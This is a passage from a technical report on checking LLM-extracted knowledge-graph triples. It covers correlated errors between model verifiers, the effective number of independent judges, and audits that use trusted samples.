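| Shami and colleagues, Gemma 2 on YAGO | Web pages | About 3 of 14 false triples | About 14% of true triples | About six minutes per triple |

Each row counts a different kind of error, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. A method that removes 95% of type violations may leave in every false claim that two people are married. Starting accuracy also differed. Apple's extraction was already 91% correct, partly because Wikipedia pages are orderly and the prompt limited the relations, while Llama's free extraction was 64.5% correct on a stricter benchmark.

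Only Loconte and colleagues compared a restricted prompt with later correction using the same models and texts, and they did not count unsupported triples. A full comparison would run one model on the same documents with a plain prompt and a restricted prompt, each with and without a verifier. People would then need to count the unsupported triples left in each version and the supported ones it lost.

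### When the verifier makes the same mistake

A second model is less useful as a checker if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was strongest for models from the same provider or family. If both models learned the same false birthplace from the web, the second will probably approve it when it judges from memory.

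Giving the verifier the source text should reduce this risk, but may not eliminate it. If a model outputs a triple about Einstein's marriage to Mileva Marić from a text that does not mention her, a verifier that also has this fact from training may judge whether the triple is true instead of whether the text supports it. Khorshidi and colleagues do not say whether their two models are related or how often both made the same mistake, so it is unclear whether shared errors explain why the Grounder left 65% of hallucinated extractions in place.

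Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Ten judges are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding more judges at the same correlation could never raise that above 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8. Shami and colleagues found something similar when four models voted on triples from FactBench using web evidence. The vote's F1 for false triples was 0.89, the same as Gemma 2's alone.

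A different kind of verifier, such as the small entailment model in PERSEUS, may still make some of the same errors as a language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge for grading text and found that the two made correlated errors. The paper could not separate several possible causes, including similar training and ambiguous grading rules. A program that checks types or searches for exact names does not inherit a language model's factual errors, although there are other errors it cannot detect.

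Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a knowledge graph, people would check some of the triples that the verifier accepted and some that it rejected. Apple's reviewers audit about 2,000 triples from ODKE+ every week and require at least 95% to be correct. Such an audit can expose false facts that both models accepted, but only a sample of the rejected triples would show how many true facts the system wrongly rejects.
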